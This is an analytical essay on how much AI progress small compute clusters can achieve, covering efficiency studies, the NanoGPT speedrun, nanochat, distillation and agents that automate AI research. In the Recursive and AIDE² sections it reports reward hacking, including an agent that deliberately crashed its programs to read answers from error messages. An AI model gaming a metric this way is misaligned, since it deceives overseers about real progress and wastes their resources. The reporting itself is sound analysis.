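Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han filled part of this gap in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the closest thing to a replication. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each stage of progress between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 26 minutes on 16 H100s. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses on different texts aren't comparable.

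At the largest budget, newer recipes improved efficiency 3.7-fold and newer data improved it 12-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the two gains would give 44-fold, so here too the separate gains overlapped. The yearly rate is about half the usual estimate of 3×. Patel and Han give several reasons for the lower rate, including that many gains may need larger models or longer contexts than they tested.

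The result on data is encouraging for small groups, because anyone can download a well-filtered collection of text and filtering may help small models most. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has to be selective about what it learns, while a large one can learn from poor text along with the good. Forethought cites a paper that found that the benefit of filtering declines with compute, until it is best not to filter at all. The gain from filtering can't continue indefinitely, though, because the supply of good text is limited.

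### The compute that discoveries took

The compute researchers need to find a method and show that it works (discovery compute) is separate from the compute a developer needs to benefit from it (use compute). A small group with enough discovery compute but too little use compute could invent a method that mainly benefits large companies. A group with enough use compute but too little discovery compute could benefit from a method only if somebody else discovered and published it.

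Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to discover 36 methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. For each method, he added up the compute for the training runs in the paper that introduced it and noted the hardware. The table converts some of his estimates into H100s.

| Method | FLOP in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
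|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 23 minutes |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 1.7 hours |
| RMSNorm (a simpler layer normalisation) | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | 6 hours |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | 27 hours |
| ZeRO (spreads training over many chips) | Negligible | 50 | Too few chips |

About half of the 36 methods would still have been possible if nobody could use more than 8 H100s, or more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2. Nine of them needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same arithmetic more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, is useful mainly to people with many chips, and testing it also takes many chips.

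Barnett weights every method equally, although some matter far more than others. But the transformer, which accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale by Gundlach's figures, was among the methods that took the least compute to discover.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and earlier research. For the transformer, this matters little, since even a hundred times the published compute would take 16 H100s only about a week. The totals also leave out later tests at larger scale, which is a more serious omission. Barnett counts the compute used in the paper that introduced a method, but companies may have used far more to make sure the method worked in a large model.

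Discovering new methods also takes more compute each year. Among methods that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used in the original experiments grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the hardware grew 2.1-fold. If this continues, discovering the median new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and a thousand H100s. Running the same experiments on sixteen chips would take five years. But researchers tend to use the compute they have, so these figures don't measure how much they need. Barnett expects that people with less compute would stop unpromising runs earlier and look for methods that suit small machines.

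### Finding a method that pays off only at scale

Whether a small group can discover a compute-dependent method depends on how much compute it takes for the method's advantage to show. The transformer's advantage showed with very little. In Gundlach's experiments with text, the transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, although Sanderson's team cites work on speech in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. Gundlach's team also found the difference in slope with three days of final experiments on eight V100s, a chip from 2017, but they had the advantage over a new method's inventors of already knowing what to look for.

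Scaling laws are a less encouraging example. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data is about as efficient as Hoffmann's at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Hoffmann's is more efficient above that. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of his models. Epoch AI's survey also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A group with 16 chips can't tell which of its own discoveries would fail this way.

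Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, since progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has described testing many ideas at small scale, moving those that work to medium scale, and adding the best to the final model. A small cluster can run the small tests but can't train the final model. A company with 500,000 chips could run 31,000 sixteen-chip experiments at once, so it has an advantage even in finding methods that work on small machines.

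Results from small experiments may be hardest to extrapolate to large scale for reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which Forethought considers probably the largest single advance of recent years. A model trained this way learns from its successful attempts, so it learns nothing if it is too weak to succeed. Nobody has yet measured how the gain from this training changes with compute.

### Secret methods and new designs

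All of these studies rely on published methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that progress shared across the field has improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while differences between developers can change the compute needed for a given capability by up to 61-fold. Not all of that difference comes from secret methods, since models from the same developer also vary widely. But if companies keep their best methods to themselves, we can't tell from public experiments whether those methods need a data centre.

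The experiments also provide little evidence about a new kind of AI. Most of them change one part of a transformer, and the only change of basic design that Gundlach's team measured was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. The kind of brain-like system Byrnes expects could have a similar problem even if it ultimately needed little compute, because after a short run it might predict text worse than a transformer of the same size. Researchers who ranked ideas by their loss in short runs would then discard it.

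## What has been built on little hardware

An ablation measures the effect of one change, while complete systems trained on a few chips show how much a small group can gain by combining many changes.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible on one server with eight H100s. They started from a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that took 45 minutes to match the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Contestants can change almost everything except the training text. Their model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on web pages it hasn't seen, and they have to submit enough runs to show that the result wasn't luck.

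METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, counted 77 records by March 2026, the fastest at about 86 seconds, 31 times faster than the original. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system had cut the time to 77 seconds. The server rents for about $24 an hour, so the price of a run has fallen from $18 to about 50 cents.

METR used an AI model to help sort the records by how original they were. Simple changes and moderately difficult adaptations account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. Techniques taken straight from papers or libraries contributed 6.7-fold, adaptations 3.0-fold, and the contestants' own inventions only 1.6-fold. One contestant, for example, got a 30% speedup mostly by switching to a newly released library for computing attention. But inventions have become more common. They account for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later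 ones. After months with little progress in 2025, the best time fell by 20% in three months. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, many of the changes responsible had not appeared outside the contest.

The one early invention was Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. An ordinary update changes a layer strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others, and Muon evens this out. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's own page from early 2025, reports that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each example, for less than 2% extra time. Other developers have since used Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. This is good evidence that a method discovered on eight chips can also work in a very large model.

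Most of the speedup came from learning more from less text. By early 2025 the training time had fallen 15-fold, while the number of training tokens had fallen about 14-fold, from 10 billion to 730 million. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by estimating the FLOP behind each record. It estimates that efficiency at this scale has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019, or 2.2-fold with better data, both below the usual estimate of 3-fold.

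Some of the gain may be specific to the contest. For 2019 to 2023, Gundlach infers a 6.8-fold improvement from the speedrun, but his team's ablations predict only 2.9-fold. He suspects that some tricks work only at one model size. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, agrees that some of them are unlikely to scale. In October 2024, Jordan used the contest's latest recipe to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a common-sense test for $233, while matching it with Karpathy's program had cost $576. The saving was 2.5-fold, compared with about 3.5-fold on the small model at the time. The two tests measure different things, but most of the gain seems to have carried over to a model twelve times larger.

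Finding these improvements costs far more than using them. In a later study, METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. Between January 2025 and March 2026, the best time fell from 3.14 minutes to 1.43. At METR's rate, that took about 1,250 hours, or roughly $190,000 at $150 an hour, while anyone can now download the result and run it for 50 cents. METR warns that its estimate is very uncertain.

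### The price of GPT-2

The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019, has about 1.5 billion parameters. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, estimates that training it took 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices a week and cost $43,000. His project nanochat is a short program that trains a small chatbot from scratch on eight H100s. He compares it with GPT-2 using a combined score on 22 benchmarks, on which GPT-2 got 0.2565. The table shows how long nanochat has taken to match that score.

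| Date | Time on 8 H100s | Cost at $24 an hour | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 | First version |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | Many changes, mostly borrowed from the speedrun |
| 2 February | 2.91 hours | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 hours | $66 | Larger batches |
| 3 March | 2.02 hours | $48 | Better training text |
| 9 March | 1.80 hours | $43 | Changes found by an AI agent |
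| Mid-March | 1.65 hours | $40 | More changes found by an AI agent |

The October time comes from Willison (2025) and the last one from Apidog's *train your own chatgpt*. The others are in nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes. After January, the largest single reduction, 27%, came from a new collection of training text. Karpathy had already tried three other collections, and each had made things worse.

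These times make the results look slightly better than they were. Karpathy repeated the 3 March run seven times, and three of the models scored below GPT-2. He counted it as a record because the average score was just above GPT-2's. The five models from 9 March did better, with an average score of 0.269.

Nanochat also shows that only some results from small models carry over to larger ones. Karpathy chose the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, using a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model worked better with batches twice as large. The AI agent's changes of 9 March, which came from experiments on a 12-layer model too, worked without trouble on a 24-layer model.

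A model at GPT-2's level is general in that it can respond to any text, but it does most things badly. The first $100 version of nanochat, which scored a little below GPT-2, got 31.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. After extra training on school mathematics, it solved 7.6% of the problems on a standard test.

Matching GPT-2 is also less impressive than its original price suggests. By the figures in Gundlach's post, OpenAI trained it on 32 devices with a combined peak speed of about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That equals 13 H100s, a small cluster by today's standards. Sixteen H100s could repeat the run with 2019 methods in about six days, for $4,500 to $6,800. The price of training GPT-2 has fallen 590-fold to $73, with a factor of about 6 coming from cheaper hardware and 93 from needing less chip time. So nanochat shows how much cheaper an old capability has become,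 but not that a small cluster can catch up with a data centre.

By Karpathy's estimate, the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a faster forecast, in which the cost of any given capability falls a thousandfold within five years. Kembery calculated that training a model like Microsoft's Phi-3 would then cost about $83 by 2029. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold fall takes seven and a half years. Karpathy thinks his rate is an underestimate, and the rate for larger models may be higher if the most important methods save more on them.

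### Tiny networks for puzzles

Two networks from 2025 with only a few million parameters attracted attention because they beat much larger language models on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test made up of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The non-profit ARC Prize runs the test. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is much harder for machines.

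*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, introduced one of the networks. It has 27 million parameters and two modules, one of which updates more slowly than the other. The network passes its answer back through itself several times to improve it. Wang's team trained it on about 1,000 puzzles, plus many altered copies with different colours and orientations, and reported scores of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5% on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize tested it on puzzles that are not public, it scored 32% and 2%.

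ARC Prize then tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them, and published the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about 5 percentage points of the original, so the two-speed design contributed little. Repeatedly refining the answer helped much more, especially during training. The altered copies of the puzzles were also essential.

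The same analysis shows why the score is weak evidence of general ability. The network trains on the example grids of the puzzles it will later have to solve and learns a separate label for each one, so it needs more training before it can attempt a new puzzle. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example grids from the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full training set. Most of its success therefore came from fitting those puzzles rather than from skills learned on others.

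Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters in two layers. It alternates between updating a scratchpad and updating its answer, using the same layers each time. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize measured 40% and 6.2% on its own puzzles. It also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus, compared with 55% for the earlier model.

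Training the Tiny Recursive Model for ARC-AGI took four H100s about three days, which would cost $580 to $860 to rent. The training used about twelve times the chip time of nanochat's January run, although nanochat's model has many more parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model saves memory by using the same parameters over and over, but each use still takes computation.

These results support the idea that a better-suited design can replace a lot of scale on a narrow task. In October 2025, a score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 was higher than several well-known language models had achieved. But frontier models have since passed 90% on the same test, and they can also write programs and answer questions, while the tiny networks can only fill in grids.

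### DeepSeek's cheap data-centre run

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a general model that came close to the best of its time for far less than people expected. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with US export rules. The run took about two months and, at $2 per chip-hour, cost $5.6 million.

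That figure covers only the final training run. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the chips themselves, which would cost about $60 million at the H100's price. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of this generation. A group that copies the published recipe can avoid much of the research cost.

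Several methods made the run cheaper:

- Mixture of experts meant that each token used only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. Running every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation, though a smaller ordinary model might have performed as well.
- DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which H800s process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In its tests, this changed the training loss by less than 0.25%.
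- A new schedule let the chips compute and exchange data at the same time, which partly made up for the slow connections.
- The model learned to predict two tokens ahead instead of one. This improved training, and it can also make the finished model generate text about 1.8 times as fast.

DeepSeek also compressed the keys and values that a model stores while generating text. Based on the dimensions in the report, storing them for 8,192 tokens takes about 0.6 gigabytes, compared with 2.7 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model.

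In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built by training V3 further. R1 learned largely by trial and error on problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and training made the better ones more likely. Comparing answers within the group removed the need for a second large network to judge them. According to the version of the R1 paper in *Nature* (2025), this stage took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

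Sixteen H100s would need just over a year to do the extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, if they had enough memory for it, and 20 years to train V3 itself. DeepSeek's training run for V3 was cheap compared with what its rivals were spending, but it used 128 times as many chips as this small cluster.

### Starting from somebody else's model

A small group can avoid most of this computation by downloading an open-weight model and training it a little more. The group can also use distillation, which means training the model on a stronger model's outputs. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did both. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 difficult questions, with reasoning and answers produced by one of Google's models. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $20 to rent for that time.

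The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. All the models except R1 itself have about 32 billion parameters.

| Model | How its developers taught it to reason | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No special reasoning training | 26.7% |
| Qwen-32B, trained by DeepSeek | Trial and error | 47.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 examples from a Google model | 56.7% |
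| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Trial and error, starting from V3 | 79.8% |

Part of s1's score comes from a technique used while the model is running. When the model was about to end its reasoning, a program added the word "Wait", which made it continue and sometimes correct its mistakes. Without this technique, s1 scored 50%.

DeepSeek found that a 32-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained by trial and error than when trained on answers from R1, a larger model. R1's answers helped because the smaller model could copy good ways of reasoning that R1 had already learned.

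But s1 started from an existing model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model of that size. The extra training for s1 took roughly 350,000 times less, about 10¹⁹ FLOP if the GPUs ran at 40% of peak speed. At that speed, sixteen H100s would have needed more than 17 years to train the starting model. Training the teacher model took additional compute.

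Kembery suggests that larger frontier models could also reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, if they help researchers find more efficient methods. He calls this a slipstream effect. Small groups would benefit from the leaders' training runs, but they would still be behind the leaders.

How far developers with little hardware trail the leading companies depends on what those companies release. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year. These estimates rely on benchmarks, and the gap could grow if companies stopped releasing their weights.

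A small cluster can run very large open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 occupies 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s. Two such servers can hold it, or a model from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 series with about 280 gigabytes to spare for the users' text. At half a byte per parameter, either model fits on one server, usually with some loss of quality. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, fits on a single H100.

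Some models would not fit on a small cluster. Lockwood guesses from GPT-4.5's price that a single copy needed about 120 GPUs. He assumes that OpenAI had the same profit margin on GPT-4.5 as on its main model, so the real number could be quite different. If he is right, a group that obtained the weights could not have run them at full precision on 16 chips.

### The strongest general models within reach

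None of these projects trained a frontier-quality general model from scratch on 16 chips, and there seems to be no public report of anyone doing so. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about secretive groups, which might hide a success, than about universities and open projects, which usually publish.

Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, from April 2024, is a better example than GPT-2 of what a small cluster could train. It has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which implies about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Microsoft used a larger cluster, but 16 H100s could do the same computation in about four and a half months, for roughly $105,000 to $160,000. Phi-3-mini scored 69% on MMLU, close to the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022.

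Within about 17 months, a small group could obtain enough compute to train a model to that level of exam performance. Phi-3-mini knew fewer facts than larger models, which Microsoft attributed to its small size. It also depended on other language models, which had generated some of its training text. A group starting in 2022 with 16 chips and only human-written text could not have trained a model the same way.

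## AI agents doing AI research on small clusters

Some of nanochat's later records came from an AI agent. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can write a program, run it, read the result and try again. Agents could drive a software feedback loop, in which each improvement helps them find the next without new chips. They could also do the work of research staff that a small group can't afford to hire. Researchers disagree about whether agents could also make up for a shortage of chips.

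### When progress speeds itself up

Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Software quality means how much research a fixed set of chips can do, so doubling it is like doubling the number of researchers. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

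Suppose AI does all the research, and the first doubling of quality takes a year. If r is 1.2, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, for each further doubling, so each one needs 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much new research as the last, and even a doubled workforce takes 1.19 times as long.

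| Doubling of software quality | Time at r = 1.2 | Time at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.7 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth | 7.6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 4.2 months | 57 months |
| All ten (about 1,000-fold) | 6.3 years | 24.6 years |

At r = 1.2, quality in the formula becomes infinite after about nine years, so real software would have to hit some limit before then.

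Estimates of r are uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, which Ho and Whitfill obtained from the history of three subfields of AI. It warns that the data are limited and the models simplified. Tadepalli's central estimate is lower, at 1.07. The simulations based on it leave out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

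Automation would still matter if r were below 1. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model with r = 0.7 in which the first year after full automation brings 3.5 years' worth of progress on the same hardware. Progress speeds up sharply because the research workforce grows suddenly when AI takes over the work, and then diminishing returns slow it down. Byrnes's sudden takeoff doesn't need the loop, since he thinks people could bring a brain-like system to that point themselves.

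### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It gives an agent one GPU and a training program of about 630 lines. The agent changes the program, trains a small language model for five minutes, keeps the change if the loss falls, and starts again. In the announcement, which Garry's List quotes, Karpathy says that the person edits a page of instructions while the agent edits the training code. The person therefore still chooses the goal and how to measure it.

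In Karpathy's best-known run, an agent worked on a 12-layer version of nanochat for about 48 hours. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports 700 experiments, and VibeCodeHQ, a blog, reports that about 20 changes lowered the loss, a success rate of roughly 3%. The gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes, which carried over to the 24-layer nanochat and cut its record time by 11%.

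Agents can also work through ideas much faster than people. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that an agent made 110 changes to the code in 12 hours. The experiments are also cheap. Even if Karpathy used a whole server with eight H100s for the 48-hour run, renting it would have cost about $1,150, plus the cost of using the agent's own model.

However, the agent improved a small chatbot at GPT-2's level, which can't do AI research. The agent itself did not get better at research, so there was no feedback loop.

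### Recursive's automated system

The start-up Recursive Superintelligence wants to build AI that improves itself. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones, and checks whether each gain is real. The company chose three tasks with clear scores and quick results. In the table, bits per byte is a measure of loss, and a kernel is a short program that carries out one operation on a GPU.

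| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Loss after five minutes on one GPU | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight H100s | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score of 235 kernels, with 1.0 as the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The autoresearch result is the most impressive. The previous best came from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents worked on the same problem. Recursive's solution trained to the quality of Karpathy's original overnight run about 1.3 times faster than the public project's solution. One of the largest gains came from a better way for the model to retain information about the last few tokens. In another test, the system started from a plain transformer and still beat the public project's result.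 Recursive acknowledges that the language models behind its system may already have been trained on many of the published techniques, so the result doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them.

The speedrun gain of 2.8% is small, though it came after two years of human effort. At METR's estimate of 16 hours of work for each 1%, a contestant would have needed about 45 hours to achieve it. The kernel result closed 18% of the gap to the estimated optimum, so further work can close at most the remaining 82%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, warns that because of such limits, an apparent acceleration could prove temporary. For example, if a kernel already runs at half its maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed.

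Before comparing results, Recursive had to remove some minor reward hacks from the public project's solution. A reward hack is a trick that raises the score without achieving what the score should measure. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that deliberately crashed its own programs because the error messages contained the answers. An unattended agent with a badly chosen metric can therefore waste a small group's chip time on improvements that aren't real.

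Recursive's system also improved small models and kernels rather than itself. Faster kernels could eventually make large models cheaper to train and run, including the ones that do research, but these experiments didn't test that.

### An agent that rewrites agents

AIDE², built by the company Weco, comes closer to self-improvement. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent rewrite another's harness, the code around a language model that determines what to try next, what information to give the model, and which solution to keep. The language models stayed the same.

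Each rewritten agent got a fixed budget to work on a set of research tasks, such as training models and improving other agents' prompts. Weco graded its solutions on hidden data. If the grade beat the previous best, that agent became the starting point for the next rewrite. Weco chose the tasks, the budget and the grading rule.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent from the main run also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks. One of these involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem that the original tasks didn't include.

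The original agent had always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final version kept several strategies going and regularly tried a new strategy on its best solution so far. It also gave the model short summaries instead of a complete history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the outside benchmarks and left more of the budget for new attempts. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although Weco hadn't selected for this. One addition, a rule meant to avoid solutions that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent picked.

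In the main run, the engineers' agent proposed all 99 rewrites, and the improved agents proposed none. To test whether the loop could sustain itself, Weco had the agent accepted at step 47 propose further rewrites and compared it with the engineers' agent over three runs each. They finished with almost identical average grades, 0.780 and 0.782. The improved agent seemed to get there in about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because three runs are too few, and say a decisive test would be too expensive. All of these results come from Weco, which built the system.

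Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field uses similar terms for different things. They sort systems by what each one improves and by how much people remain involved. The three projects above are early steps on both counts, because people chose every goal and none of the projects improved a language model and then used it to do the next round of research.

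### Renting researchers from a data centre

The small machines in these projects mainly run the experiments. The agents usually rely on models that large companies train and run in data centres. AIDE² used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to propose rewrites and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to carry out the research tasks. Wang (2026), in *Automatic research from mathematics to AI research*, used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that tests optimisers, and ran the experiments on one or two servers with A40s, an older and slower kind of GPU.

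For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect set 18 leading models to work on the same optimiser contest. It did 153 runs, each on eight H200s, a successor to the H100 with more memory. The longest run lasted eight days. At the H100's rental price, the chips alone for that run would cost $3,100 to $4,600, which a university group could afford. But Prime Intellect has no strong conviction that methods from such contests scale up or that developers would use them to train real models.

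A small group could avoid renting by running an open-weight model on its own chips. As the previous section showed, 16 H100s can hold even a trillion-parameter model. But running the agents would take up chips that the group also needs for experiments.

### What the large laboratories report

Large companies can use agents on the whole process of building a frontier model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects much of what they have published. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold. In a survey for the report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from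 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. In METR's survey of technical workers, the self-reported gain was only 1.4- to 2-fold. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who saw some marketing in Anthropic's account along with a lot of sincere belief.

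*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses these numbers to estimate whether the loop can already sustain itself. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the common scale from Ho's 2025 paper. Doubling a method's efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The paper assumes that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. Progress then sustains itself only if the 4.5 extra points at least double research productivity, which the paper approximates as a gain of at least 15% per point.

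The best Claude model in the comparison scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Even a fourfold rise in productivity over those 16 points, which the paper considers very likely an overestimate, would be only about 9% per point. By this calculation, the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although the gain per point has probably been increasing.

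The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency rises 10-fold a year, as in Epoch's estimate, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A fourfold productivity gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain, at 4.4% per point, would not. But OpenAI's rapid increase in coding agents suggests research inputs are growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. In METR's July 2026 note, two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as very loose and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

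Nathan Lambert expects smaller gains. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding agents and compute produces more and more repetition and waste. He expects models to become central to AI development, but thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

### Do experiments need more compute?

Even a perfect researcher needs chips to test ideas. People disagree about how far better thinking can make up for fewer or smaller experiments. A capable researcher can choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from each result. More efficient training methods also let the same chips run more experiments on models of a given quality.

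Davidson thinks software could drive an acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth becomes explosive within six years, even with bottlenecks, as long as automation spreads fast enough. But the simulation also includes progress in other sectors and a growing economy that pays for more research, so it doesn't show that a group with 16 chips could achieve the same result through software alone.

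Companies' spending suggests that experiments matter a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch, discuss the possibility that research labour and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other.

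Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute contribute equally at first, and then agents multiply the labour 1,000-fold while the number of chips stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises 266-fold. If it is 0.5, output doubles, and extra labour could not raise it further.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the elasticity is above 1, so compute and labour are substitutes. An alternative model accounts for the growth of the largest AI models, which means the same chips can run fewer experiments at full scale. In that model, compute and labour are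 complements. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, which can't be determined from these data.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly concludes, from limited data, that software alone probably can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could find out by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or more cheaply by asking managers how much progress they would expect from doubling each.

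Recursive evidently wants more compute than its benchmarks require. Amazon has announced a $410 million, multi-year agreement under which Recursive and Amazon's cloud division will build infrastructure for large-scale automated AI research. At $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent 16 H100s for almost a thousand years. Recursive's founders don't seem to expect a small cluster to be enough, though a company with a lot of money may buy chips simply to go faster. AIDE² ran into a similar limit on a smaller scale. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that agents like theirs shift part of the bottleneck from engineers to compute.

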